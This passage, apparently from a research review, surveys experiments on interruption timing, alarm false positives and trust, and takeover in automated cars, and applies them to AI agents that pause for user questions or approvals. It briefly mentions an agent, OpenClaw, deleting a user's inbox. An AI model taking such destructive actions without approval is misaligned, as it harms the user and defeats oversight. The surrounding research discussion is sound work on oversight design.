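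In the tank game, interruptions slowed players down. In the UNRAVEL task they mostly caused errors, and the delay was only about 0.3 seconds after the longer interruptions and undetectable after the shorter ones. The difference may be due to what people could see when they came back. A detailed display lets people work out where they were, which takes time but prevents mistakes. Interruptions would therefore probably delay someone editing a document, as in the tank game, and mostly cause errors for someone following a procedure from memory, as in the UNRAVEL task.

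### Choosing the moment

Interruptions should be less disruptive at breakpoints, the moments between two units of a task, when people have little to hold in mind. Someone who has just finished a paragraph has fewer half-completed goals to lose than someone in the middle of a sentence.

Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, tested the effect of interruption timing with 50 people. The main tasks took about 30 seconds each and included adding numbers, counting words and answering questions about a passage. The side tasks took about 20 seconds each and involved choosing a headline for a news summary or deciding what to do with some shares. One group of 25 received the side tasks between main tasks, and the other about halfway through a main task. Everyone did the same amount of work, so the groups differed only in timing.

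| Measure | Side task between main tasks | Side task during a main task |
|---|---|---|
| Annoyance at receiving a side task (1 to 25) | 7.29 | 11.40 |
| Annoyance at doing the side task itself (1 to 25) | 7.57 | 12.85 |
| Errors per main task | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Rise in anxiety over the session (scale from 20 to 80) | 6.28 | 11.72 |

By these averages, a badly timed side task was 56 percent more annoying to receive, although the paper reports 64 percent. The increase ranged from 31 percent for reading to 106 percent for counting. People who received a side task halfway through a main task also took 3 to 27 percent longer to finish the main task, not counting the time spent on the side task.

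The second row of the table is perhaps the most relevant to agents. People found the same news summaries and share decisions themselves more annoying when they arrived at a bad time. Users may therefore judge an agent's question too harshly because of what they were doing when it arrived. They may also answer it less carefully. People finished side tasks about 15 percent faster when these interrupted a main task, apparently to get back to it, although this difference could be due to chance.

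People in the group with badly timed side tasks made about twice as many errors as the others. They made just as many errors on uninterrupted main tasks as on interrupted ones. Bailey and Konstan suggest that these people were holding back some attention because they expected an interruption. The experiment wasn't designed to test this explanation, but if it is right, expecting an interruption can cause errors even when none comes.

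Interruptions at breakpoints still caused some annoyance. The harder the main task, the more people disliked receiving a side task, even just after finishing. One participant wanted a short break first. People may need a few seconds to stop thinking about a difficult task, so interrupting them the moment they finish may be slightly too early.

These breakpoints were between whole tasks, where they are easy to identify. Adamczyk and Bailey, in *If Not Now, When?* (2004), looked for smaller breakpoints within a task. They showed 25 people recordings of someone working at a computer and asked them to mark where one unit of activity ended and the next began. The points that most people agreed on became the predicted best moments to interrupt. Another 16 people then corrected a document, summarized a short film clip and searched for a professor's publication. A full-screen news item interrupted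 them at a predicted best moment, a predicted worst moment, a random moment or not at all. In the document task, the predicted best moment was just after finishing a correction and the predicted worst was while making one.

People rated their annoyance 56 percent higher and their frustration 49 percent higher when interrupted at the worst moments than at the best. The paper's introduction instead describes the annoyance figure as a reduction from worst to best, which would make the worst moments more than twice as annoying. Timing had no detectable effect on the resumption lag, but the software recorded events only to the nearest second, so it could have missed a difference as small as the one Altmann and Trafton found.

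Participants also answered the question "How respectful was the application of your task?" They rated it 43 percent more respectful when it interrupted at the best moments than at the worst, and 27 percent more respectful than at random moments. They took good timing as a sign of consideration, even though the application was the same each time and had no information about their task. An experimenter watched the screen from another computer and triggered the news items by hand.

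Respect differs from trust, since someone may consider a program polite and still doubt its answers. In Lee and See's terms, good timing probably affects beliefs about the system's process and purpose more than beliefs about its performance. The study was also small, and one of its three tasks exaggerated the effect of timing. At the worst moment in the film task, the news item covered the clip while it was still playing, and few real notifications are that disruptive.

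The effect of an interruption can depend on how early in a task it comes, as well as on whether it falls at a breakpoint. Cutrell, Czerwinski and Horvitz sent instant messages to people searching through lists, and found that people were more likely to forget what they were looking for if the message came early in the search. The memory model may explain this, because someone who has just started has brought the goal to mind only a few times.

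### Who decides when

A system can choose when to interrupt or let the user choose. In *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, McFarlane (2002) distinguished four ways of arranging this.

| Method | How it works | Example with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The system interrupts as soon as it has something to say | A window opens and asks for approval |
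| Negotiated | The system announces that it needs the person, who decides when to respond | A counter shows that two questions are waiting |
| Mediated | Another program judges when the person is free | A notification manager holds the question until a meeting ends |
| Scheduled | Interruptions come at times arranged in advance | The agent reports every half hour |

The "question box" in Fleming and Cohen's mail agent was a form of negotiation, and Horvitz's systems for holding back email alerts were mediators. McFarlane compared the four methods with 36 people who played a simple computer game while a matching task interrupted them. No method was best on every measure. Negotiation worked well overall, but people used their control to postpone interruptions, so it was a poor choice when even a small delay mattered. People responded fastest when interrupted immediately, but they played the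 game worse.

Control over the timing of interruptions doesn't always help. Altmann and Trafton mention a 1989 experiment in which it had no effect, and suggest people may have found other ways to work around the interruptions. Control probably helps most when people can use it to reach a breakpoint before they respond.

An agent may be unable to continue until the user answers its question, a problem that McFarlane's game didn't include. A user who leaves a question for an hour may come back to find that the agent has done nothing. Negotiation therefore suits an agent best when it has other work to do while it waits.

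### Interruptions at work

In laboratory experiments, people take seconds to return to an interrupted task. Articles about office life often say that they take 23 minutes, but that figure measures something different.

Mark, Gonzalez and Harris (2005), in *No Task Left Behind?*, followed 24 information workers and timed their activities. They grouped each worker's activities by purpose into "working spheres", such as preparing a particular contract. People spent about 11 minutes in a sphere before switching to another, and 57 percent of the spheres were interrupted. People usually returned to interrupted work the same day, after an average of about 25 minutes, and had typically worked on more than two other things in the meantime.

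The more precise figure of 23 minutes and 15 seconds comes from a 2006 Gallup interview with Gloria Mark. Many articles instead cite *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, a 2008 paper she published with two colleagues, but it doesn't contain the figure. In the paper's experiment, people who were interrupted finished their work sooner than others, with no loss of quality, but felt more stress, frustration and time pressure.

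People therefore spent most of the 23 minutes doing other work, some of which may have been more urgent, rather than trying to concentrate. A user who takes ten seconds to answer an agent's question and goes straight back to a spreadsheet will lose far less time. But they may not go straight back if they notice other messages while answering.

*Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (Iqbal and Horvitz, 2007) recorded the computer activity of 27 people for two weeks. When an email or instant message drew someone away from a task, that person spent nearly ten minutes on the diversion, then another 10 to 15 minutes before returning to focused work on the task. These times include whatever else people chose to do before returning, and records of this kind cannot show how soon they would have changed tasks without the alert.

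The 2008 experiment suggests why records of output may not show the harm from interruptions. People who fall behind can hurry, so they finish the work but feel more stress. An employer who measured only finished tasks might conclude that interruptions were harmless or even useful.

In *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors*, Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues (2005) tried to predict when office workers could be interrupted. They used about 600 hours of recordings from the offices of four people, who reported at intervals how interruptible they were. From the recordings, the researchers noted what simple sensors would have detected, such as speech, telephone use and keyboard activity. A statistical model based on this information could distinguish the times when people least wanted an interruption from other times with about 78 percent accuracy, roughly matching human observers who watched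 the recordings. However, always guessing that interruptions were acceptable would have been right about 68 percent of the time, so the sensor information improved accuracy by only about ten percentage points.

Sensors like these detect conversations much better than concentration. Someone silently working through a hard problem may look the same as someone reading the news. Software that can see which document a person is editing has a better chance of finding the breakpoints that Adamczyk and Bailey used, but it has to observe the person's other work, which many users might not want an agent to do.

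### Programming assistants that speak first

Interrupting at breakpoints has recently become a design rule for AI assistants. *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes Codellaborator, a programming assistant the team built to offer help without waiting for a request. It tracks the programmer's activity in the editor and uses a set of rules to step in at the boundaries between tasks. It can send a message or change the code directly.

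Eighteen people tried three versions of a programming assistant. The first responded only to prompts and comments in the code. The second offered help at task boundaries but gave no visible sign of what it was doing. The third, the full Codellaborator, offered help at the same points but showed where it was working with its own cursor. It also let people hold separate conversations attached to particular lines of code.

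People understood the assistant's responses faster when it offered help at task boundaries than when they had to prompt it. But the version without a cursor also disrupted their work and left them less aware of what the assistant was doing. The full version reduced both problems considerably. Some participants still worried that they understood their own code less well when an assistant did so much of the work.

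Both of the versions that spoke first used the same timing rules, so we can't tell from this experiment how disruptive they would have been at random moments. The results do show that people need to see what the assistant is working on, even when it interrupts at a breakpoint. This fits the evidence that visible cues help people recover their place.

### Waiting for an agent

Codellaborator's users were writing code themselves, but people who hand a whole task to an agent often have nothing to do until it finishes, and may start something else. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a study also led by Kevin Pu, calls these gaps "agent micro-waits".

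The researchers first interviewed 12 employees of a large technology company who used agents daily. Most could not predict how long a run would take. One said it might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten often watched the agent in case it made a mistake, although they tended to feel this wasted their time. Eleven switched to other work at least sometimes, and seven turned to their phones or social media. One participant regularly missed the end of a run despite trying to watch for it.

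In one trial, 16 people used agents to make short videos or build small web tools. For one of their two tasks, they had Sidecar, a chat panel beside the agent that listed decisions the agent had made and suggested ideas to explore. Without Sidecar, the median wait for the agent was 76 seconds. Participants left the agent's browser tab during 26 of 56 waits and spent 35 percent of their waiting time elsewhere. With Sidecar, they left during 7 of 63 waits and spent 13 percent of their waiting time elsewhere.

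Participants also rated their attention as less fragmented with Sidecar (a median of 3 out of 7, compared with 6 without it), but their median rating for mental demand doubled from 2.5 to 5. Sidecar kept people from switching tasks by giving them more to think about while they stayed with the agent. One participant described a loop in which each suggestion led to another before they had dealt with the first.

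Pu and colleagues argue that leaving an agent to work differs from an ordinary interruption such as a phone call, during which a person can forget about the report they were writing. The agent's user has to remember, while doing something else, that the agent may finish, get stuck or need an answer at any moment. Six participants, one of whom said "your vigilance is everywhere," described being pulled back from a side task to deal with the agent as an additional interruption.

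This resembles the pattern of errors in Bailey and Konstan's experiment, where people who expected interruptions made more mistakes even on tasks that were not interrupted. If expecting an interruption caused these mistakes, an agent that might need its user at any time could make the user worse at other work even if it never asked a question. The agent might avoid some of this by saying at the start when it would next need the user. The user could then stop watching for it until that time, though neither study tested this.

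The 16 participants worked on assigned tasks in a single session and knew that the researchers were observing them, so they probably left less often than they would have at their own desks. Even so, they were elsewhere during nearly half of the waits without Sidecar. An agent that needs an answer should therefore be ready for a user who is either watching or busy with something else.

### When the question comes from an agent

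Bailey, Konstan and Carlis (2000) observed in *Measuring the Effects of Interruptions on Task Performance in the User Interface* that as users hand over more control to the computer, an application that needs their attention risks interrupting them in the middle of another task. But the experiments that followed used news items, share prices and radar screens, which had nothing to do with the participants' work, whereas an agent's question is about something the user asked for.

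Users should find an agent's question more welcome than the interruptions in these experiments, since they gain something by answering. Asking which of two clients an invoice is for prevents a mistake, unlike showing a news item halfway through a sum. But answering may be harder, because a user called back by an agent must first catch up on its work, while participants choosing a headline needed only the text in front of them.

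In terms of the memory model, a user who has moved on to other work has to recover two goals when the agent asks a question. The first is the delegated task, a suspended goal that has been fading from memory since the user left it. After answering, the user has to suspend that goal again and recover the goal of the work the agent interrupted. A user who is still watching the agent does not have to recover either goal.

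Under the model, the best cues for an agent to include in its question are things that the user had in view when they handed over the task, such as their own instructions or the file as it was then. Even an accurate, well-written new summary of the agent's progress has no links to the user's memory of the task. By changing files in the meantime, the agent may also have altered the cues that the user would have relied on. Hodgetts and Jones found that changed cues slowed people down after a short break from a puzzle. The effect could be larger for someone returning to a program that an agent has rewritten, although a good summary might make up for some of it.

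The right breakpoint also depends on whether the user is watching the agent work. If they are, the agent should ask between steps of its own work, when the state of the task is easiest to understand. Once the user has left to do something else, it should ask between steps of that activity. The agent usually can't see what the user is doing, so it can leave the timing to a program that can, let the user respond when they are ready, or ask before they leave.

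The case for asking a question is strongest before the user leaves, when they still have the task in mind, aren't yet busy with anything else and don't have to come back. Gulati and colleagues' finding that an answer about the goal is worth most near the start of a run also supports asking early. Cutrell's finding that early interruptions do more harm does not conflict with this, because it concerned interruptions early in the user's own search. It does imply that an agent should avoid calling someone back just after they have started something new, which could happen if the agent ran for a minute before discovering that it needed to ask.

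An agent can't ask every question at the start, because it often learns what it needs to know by doing the work. If the user has moved on to other work by the time a question comes up, the experiments support the prediction that the question will be more annoying, and the agent will seem less considerate, if it interrupts the user in the middle of a subtask rather than at a breakpoint. The difference should be larger if the other work is difficult. If the user is only watching the agent, timing should make little difference.

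Both laboratory experiments found that annoyance rose by about half. That figure is probably too high for a useful question that only the user can answer, since people have a reason to want it. It may be about right for a needless request, which is as little use to the user as an unrelated news item. If so, agents that ask many needless questions would benefit most from better timing, though not asking those questions would help more.

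There is less evidence that timing affects how competent people think an agent is, or how closely they check its work. Adamczyk and Bailey measured respect, but neither they nor Bailey and Konstan measured trust or reliance. Later experiments with language-model assistants have tested whether people prefer help that waits for a suitable moment. The older studies suggest that they would, as long as waiting doesn't leave the agent idle for long or let it continue on a wrong assumption.

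## Experiments on false alarms, missed alarms and trust

An agent that stops before deleting a folder works much like an alarm on a control panel. Both are meant to alert a person only when something may be wrong, but both can raise false alarms or miss real problems. Interruption research mostly measured time, errors and annoyance. Alarm research, much of it about aircraft and military systems, also measured whether people believe the alarms and whether they keep checking for themselves.

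### Hits, misses and false alarms

Engineers describe alarms with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on unclear evidence. When an agent stops before a harmful action, that is a hit, and when it goes ahead, that is a miss. Stopping before a harmless action is a false alarm, and going ahead is a correct rejection.

The system gives each action a score for how dangerous it looks and stops the action if the score passes a threshold. Harmful actions score higher on average, but some look routine and some harmless ones look dangerous, so no threshold separates the two completely. A lower threshold catches more harmful actions but also stops more harmless ones. Only a better detector can catch more harmful actions while stopping fewer harmless ones. In the theory, d′ measures a detector's quality as the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless actions,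 in standard deviations.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of which would do harm, and stops before 90 percent of the harmful actions and 5 percent of the harmless ones. It stops before 9 harmful actions and about 50 harmless ones, so only about 15 percent of its stops are warranted. Although the agent sounds accurate, its false alarms outnumber its warranted stops because harmful actions are so rare. This is known as the base-rate problem.

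If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, this detector has a d′ of about 2.9. Moving its threshold has these effects:

| Threshold | Harmful actions stopped (of 10) | Harmless actions stopped (of 990) | Share of stops that are warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7.3 | 10 | 42% |
| Middle | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| Low | 9.9 | 272 | 3.5% |

If the agent stopped before 90 percent of harmful actions, it would have to stop before fewer than 1 percent of harmless ones for half of its stops to be justified.

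Even so, the agent should stop at every flagged action if the harm would be irreversible. In the calendar example, the program was right to ask a user who was free about an irreversible action whenever the chance that they didn't want it was above 2 percent. Here a flagged action has a 15 percent chance of being harmful, compared with about 0.1 percent for an unflagged one.

Designers of safety-critical alarms usually make the same choice and set a low threshold, because a miss can kill someone.

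### Compliance and reliance on silence

An alarm also gives information when it doesn't sound. In papers from 2001 and 2004, Joachim Meyer therefore distinguished compliance, which is responding when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is assuming all is well when it doesn't. In principle, compliance should depend only on how often the alarm is right when it sounds, and reliance only on how often silence is right. At the middle threshold in the table, the alarm is right 15 percent of the time and silence 99.9 percent of the time, so a perfectly rational user would doubt each stop but leave the agent alone between stops.

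*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether people's compliance and reliance are independent. Thirty-two students used a joystick to follow a drifting target on the top half of a screen. The bottom half showed a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and the students had to press a key when its value left a safe range. After practice, each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge failed in half of them. The students earned bonuses for performance and were told to treat the two tasks as equally important.

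One group of students had no aid. The other three groups had an aid that said "one" when it detected a failure. One group's aid was always right. Another's caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, and the last group's gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect aids were right in 60 percent of trials, and the students using them knew in advance which kind of mistake to expect.

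| Measure | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to report a failure after a true alarm | 0.91 (no alarm) | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Agreed with a true alarm | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreed with a false alarm | – | – | 35% | – |
| Agreed with correct silence | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Agreed with a missed failure | – | – | – | 5% |
| Accuracy in detecting failures (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

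Misses had the effect Meyer's distinction predicts. Students whose aid missed failures watched the gauge themselves and caught nearly all of them, but when the aid raised an alarm, they responded as fast as students with the perfect aid. Students whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond, though they usually still agreed with true alarms, apparently after checking the gauge.

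False alarms also reduced students' reliance on the aid when it was silent. The aid with false alarms never missed a failure, so students using it could have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. But they followed the target worse than students with the perfect aid, even in trials with no alarm and no failure, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Their average tracking error before any alarm or failure was 243, compared with 182 for students whose aid missed failures, though this difference could be due to chance. The report gives the error as 131 with the perfect aid and 98 with no aid, but says tracking was better with the perfect aid, so those two figures are probably swapped.

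Dixon and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Frequent alarms may draw attention to the gauge. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so people may conclude that the aid is bad in general and stop distinguishing between its kinds of error. Or they may check the gauge in advance so they can judge the next alarm sooner, although their slow responses are evidence against this explanation.

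An eye-tracking study of simulated drone flights supports the same conclusion, although its groups had only seven or eight people each after the researchers dropped one participant. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues gave pilots aids that were 60 percent reliable. Frequent false alarms led the pilots to look at the instruments that the alarm was supposed to monitor for them.

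It is less clear that misses leave compliance intact. In an experiment with aids between 55 and 100 percent reliable, false alarms mainly reduced compliance and misses mainly reduced reliance on silence, but each kind of error also reduced the other response to a lesser extent.

One experiment found a benefit from false alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) varied the threshold of an alert that warned pilots of nearby traffic. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied less but did better at their simultaneous flying task. A lower threshold also means fewer misses, so they may have felt safer leaving the traffic display alone. The students in Dixon's experiment had the same reason to relax but didn't, perhaps because their aid gave a false alarm in 80 percent of the trials without a failure. A moderate number of false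 alarms may reassure people that the system will detect real problems, until there are so many that people decide it doesn't work.

### When an imperfect aid is worse than none

The students whose aid gave frequent false alarms detected failures less accurately than students with no aid. They could have done just as well as the unaided group by ignoring the aid, but people apparently find it hard to ignore a poor one. In a 2007 review of experiments that compared people with and without an imperfect aid, Wickens and Dixon estimated that aids usually helped if they were right more than about 70 percent of the time. Less reliable aids usually made people perform worse than they would have alone.

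Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), working for the US Federal Aviation Administration, later repeated the exercise with formal statistics in *Separation Management*. They combined 12 studies and estimated the crossover at 65 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 39 to 72 percent, so the true figure could be well below the one Wickens and Dixon gave. Bartlett and McCarley's results in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* fit either estimate. Aids that were 85 or 96 percent reliable improved people's ability to detect a signal, but one that was 60 percent reliable did not.

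The crossover is of little use for judging an agent because it is based on the share of all decisions that are correct. The agent in the earlier example is right about 95 percent of the time, far above either estimate of the crossover, because it correctly leaves 940 harmless actions alone. An agent that never stopped for anything would be right 99 percent of the time. In the experiments, failures were usually common enough for this measure to be informative.

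Rein's team ran into this problem when they scored Conflict Probe, a program that warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes before two aircraft may come too close. It scored above 65 percent when they counted every pair of aircraft that it correctly ignored, and below the bottom of the confidence interval when they counted none. The agent in the example would score about 15 percent by the second method. The researchers also looked for a crossover in the share of alarms that were warranted, which would be a better guide for agents, but they found no reliable link between that share and how well people did in the 12 studies.

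The reviews only included experiments in which people could see the raw data and knew that the aid made mistakes. Many people who use agents have neither advantage. Someone who has to open several files to judge one request has a harder task than a student in an experiment who can glance at a gauge. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) reports two experiments in which 208 and 163 people decided whether to close a school because of expected snow. Access to the raw data behind the forecast was one of the factors that affected how they used it.

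### Alarms that state their confidence

A yes-or-no alarm discards information, because a score just above the threshold triggers the same alarm as one far above it. A graded alarm shows how likely the danger is. The agent in the example could use the high threshold for a strong warning and the middle one for a weak warning. It would then give about 17 strong warnings, 42 percent of them warranted, and about 41 weak ones, 4 percent of them warranted. The user could tell which warnings deserve attention, even though the detector is no better.

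The agent might then halt for strong warnings and collect the weak ones in a list, like the "question box" in Fleming and Cohen's mail agent. This works if the user can undo the actions on the list. Otherwise it is risky, because the list contains on average nearly two of the ten harmful actions. A 4 percent chance of irreversible harm is also above the 2 percent at which the program in the calendar example should ask.

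Finer grading has not always helped. Wickens and Colcombe also varied the number of alert levels, and pilots did no better with three than with two. A pilot may be too busy flying to distinguish a moderate warning from a serious one. Someone reading an agent's request at a desk has more time, but a risk label helps only if it is accurate. If nine in ten requests labelled "high risk" are harmless, people will learn to ignore the label too.

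### The missing cry-wolf effect in air traffic control

Researchers call it the cry-wolf effect when false alarms make people respond late, or not at all, to true ones. Investigators have partly blamed the effect for some aircraft collisions, according to *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009). Air traffic control seemed a likely place to find it. A program called Conflict Alert uses each aircraft's speed and heading to project its path two or three minutes ahead, and if aircraft are going to come too close, it makes their labels flash on the radar screen. Controllers complain about false alerts. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62 percent of these alerts in centres handling cruising aircraft were a nuisance, as were 91 percent of warnings that an aircraft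 was too low. The estimates were based partly on whether and when controllers responded, so they may have counted some alerts that controllers wrongly ignored as nuisances.

In a related paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), Wickens's team examined radar recordings around 497 alerts at five facilities to determine whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course and how long that took. They found that 47 percent of the alerts were false. At facilities with more false alerts, controllers did not respond to true alerts more slowly or less often, and aircraft did not come too close to each other more often. Controllers often acted before the alert appeared.

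About 53 percent of the controllers' alerts were true, compared with 56 percent of the alarms that students heard in Dixon's experiment, so the share of false alarms can't explain why the controllers did better. A more likely reason is that the controllers were already watching the aircraft. If they had usually noticed the problem first, the alert only confirmed what they knew, and earlier false alarms had little chance to affect them. Many false alerts probably also made sense to them. A program that projects each aircraft's path as a straight line will raise an alert about one that is due to turn, and the controller who ordered the turn can see why. Controllers are also trained professionals who know that ignoring a true alert could lead to a collision, while the students could only lose part of a bonus.

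The study compared only five facilities, and those with the most false alerts may have differed in other ways, such as having busier or more experienced staff. Also, when a controller acted before the alert, we can't tell how they would have responded to it. The recordings are good evidence that controllers coped with the false alerts, but not that someone who depended on the alerts would have coped as well.

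*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes a system in West Africa that produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, of which experts judged 313 to be false. The study suggests that when frequent false alerts sound the same as other alarms, people may disregard those alarms too, a cry-wolf effect. An agent that uses the same approval window for reading a web page and deleting a folder risks the same problem.

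Unlike controllers, people who hand a job to an agent are often doing something else and don't know a problem is coming until the agent stops. This is probably the most important difference, and it should make an alarm's record of false alarms matter more to agent users.

### Patience, politeness and undeserved trust

Trust in an alarm or aid depends on more than its reliability. Parasuraman and Miller tested this in 2004 with 16 people, some of them pilots, who used an automated aid to diagnose engine faults in a simulated aircraft. The aid's advice was right either 80 or 60 percent of the time. One version of the aid kept interrupting people and the other did not. The researchers called this difference "etiquette", meaning whether the machine behaves as people expect a considerate colleague to.

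People trusted the patient aid more than the interrupting one and performed better with it. Those who had the patient aid at 60 percent reliability performed almost as well as those who had the interrupting aid at 80 percent. The study had only 16 participants, so the size of this benefit is very uncertain.

In *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust*, Guyton (2021) tried to extend the result to a much larger group. He had 208 students match taxis to customers, or friendly units to enemy units on a battlefield, with help from an aid that was 60 or 80 percent reliable. After each answer, half of the students received polite feedback, such as "I'm sorry, that's incorrect, you will get the next one". The others saw messages such as "you are wrong, you cost the company the fare".

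Politeness made almost no difference to trust. In the battlefield task, average trust was 222 out of 400 with either kind of feedback. In the taxi task, it was 225 with polite feedback and 224 with rude feedback. Only one of the four questions in the trust scale showed an effect of politeness, and it barely measures trust in the aid because it asked how confident people were that they could do the task without it. The published version, catlab's *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* (2024), reports that rude feedback made people rely on the aid more, increased their workload and lowered their confidence in themselves. People may be more willing to let the machine decide after reading that they cost the company a fare.

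This suggests that patience mattered more than courtesy in Parasuraman and Miller's earlier experiment. It doesn't refute their result, because Guyton varied the wording of comments on people's own answers, not whether the aid interrupted them. Similarly, Adamczyk and Bailey found that people rated an application as more respectful when it interrupted them at a better moment. An agent will probably gain little by apologizing for a badly timed request.

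Whether a patient aid deserves the extra trust depends on what people trust it to do. People worked better with it, so they were right to prefer it. In Lee and See's terms, its patience was sound evidence about the system's process. But the aid with 60 percent reliability still gave wrong advice two times in five, and its patience did not make its advice more likely to be correct. Someone who checks its advice less because it is pleasant to work with trusts its performance too much. Good timing is therefore safest in agents that are already reliable, where it removes a reason to reject useful help.

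A system that holds back too much to avoid interrupting users can also cause them to miss information. *Considering Etiquette in the Design of an Adaptive System* (Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues, 2012) describes a message system for soldiers that estimated from brain and heart sensors when the wearer was overloaded. It then sent low-priority radio messages to a handheld computer as text, while urgent messages still came through by radio after a louder tone. Overloaded users did better at their main task when the system held messages back, but they knew less about what was happening in their other tasks.

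Fewer interruptions may not always bring more trust. In *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026), 32 people compared three versions of a system that helps with taking medicine. The fully automatic version interrupted people less but did not earn more trust or satisfaction, and they rated it lower for safety, dignity and control. Only 3 people ranked it first, while 17 preferred one of the less automated versions and 12 the other. A system that files newsletters might well get a different result, because many people want a say in decisions about their medicine.

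### What alarms predict about agents

Needless requests should make people take later requests less seriously, but the effect will probably look different from the one in alarm experiments. People who distrust an alarm can ignore it and carry on working, but an agent waits for a response to its approval request, and the quickest way to get rid of the request is to approve it. A cry-wolf effect in agents should therefore appear as faster approvals with less reading, whereas an alarm would get slower responses or none. For clarifying questions, it should appear as hasty answers or as telling the agent to decide for itself.

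The students in Dixon's experiment slowed down to check, so fast approval isn't inevitable. They had the evidence on the same screen, a bonus for accuracy and only one other task. People will probably keep checking an agent's requests if each request shows everything they need to judge it, and approve blindly if checking means reading through a long history. The number of needless requests also matters. More than half of the alarms were true both in Dixon's experiment and at the air traffic facilities, but when an agent watches for rare harms, only one in seven of its stops may be warranted. Neither study shows how people behave when so few stops are warranted, but they seem unlikely to do better. Records of real approvals, and of warnings in browsers and hospitals, are a more direct test.

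First impressions may be hard to reverse. Experimenters gave some people an aid that started at 50 percent reliability, and their trust in it fell even as it improved. Trust rose among people whose aid started at 70 percent. Users may therefore still find an agent annoying if it asks too much in its first week, even after its designers have fixed the problem. This is a reason to start with few, clearly warranted requests, although new users also have the most reason to want checks.

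Missed requests should make people less willing to leave an agent unwatched, but only if they find out about them. In Dixon's experiment, a green or red flash after every trial told students whether they had been right, so they always learned of a failure that they and the aid had both missed. An agent's user may discover a wrongly deleted file weeks later, or never. Until then, users will treat each run without a request as evidence that the agent is safe to leave alone, and will leave it alone for longer than its record justifies. This reliance should fall suddenly after a failure they can't overlook, as Summer Yue's presumably did when OpenClaw began to delete her inbox.

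Needless requests may also reduce this willingness, as false alarms did for Dixon's students. This prediction is weaker, because the pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's experiment seemed to relax when their alert erred toward warning them. If it holds for agents, users would keep watching an agent that asks about everything, even when it had nothing to ask. The agent would then lose much of its value, even if it never let a harmful action through.

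## Experiments on systems that hand control back to a person

Answering an approval request only requires a person to make a decision, but after a hand-back they also have to do the work. If a coding agent gives up partway through changing a program, the user has to catch up on the changes and then repair the code, perhaps after weeks of not writing any. Researchers described both difficulties, catching up and being out of practice, in industrial control rooms in the 1980s, and have since run many experiments on them with automated cars.

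### Why automation leaves people unprepared

In her classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation weakens the abilities people need when they have to take over. She was writing mainly about industrial plants that run automatically while an operator watches. Designers automate what they can, often because they think people are unreliable, and leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, including taking over when the automatic system fails.

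Practised operators can move a process to a new level with a few adjustments, but without recent practice they overcorrect and the output swings around the target. An expert who has only been watching may therefore control the process like a beginner, unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy control. When an operator has to take over, the plant is usually behaving abnormally, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day.

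The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing now, which takes time to learn. Bainbridge noted that operators who control a plant by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to take over at once has only minimal information to act on. Operators can't avoid this by watching all the time, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens.

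She suggested shutting the plant down automatically where this is simple and cheap, and otherwise letting operators control it by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator. Operators of the most successful systems may need the most training, since they get the least practice. Her paper argues from other people's studies and from observations of plants, and reports no experiment of its own. If her argument applies to agents, each improvement in reliability makes the remaining hand-backs harder for the user. The formulas that recommend fewer checks for a more reliable agent don't account for this effect.

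### How quickly drivers take over

A conditionally automated car drives itself on some roads and lets the driver read or watch a film, but the driver has to take over when the car reaches its limits. The car signals this with a takeover request. Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request until the driver steers, brakes or presses a button.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. Takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. To explain this variation, the researchers compared conditions within the same study. Each comparison in the last three rows below draws on only four or five studies.

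| Condition | Compared with | Difference in average takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| More time available | Less time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | Not holding one | +1.33 s |
| Hands-free visual task | No other task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover | First takeover | −1.00 s |
| Eyes closed | Alert, with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Request by sound or by vibration | Visual request only | −1.41 s |
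| Request the driver could anticipate | Unexpected request | −0.54 s |

A slow takeover isn't necessarily bad. Drivers who have more time use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, and in one experiment with a 60-second countdown they took nearly 20 seconds to take over. Some of the fastest responses involved dangerously hard braking or steering. Average response times also leave out people who never responded, so they make takeovers look somewhat safer than they were.

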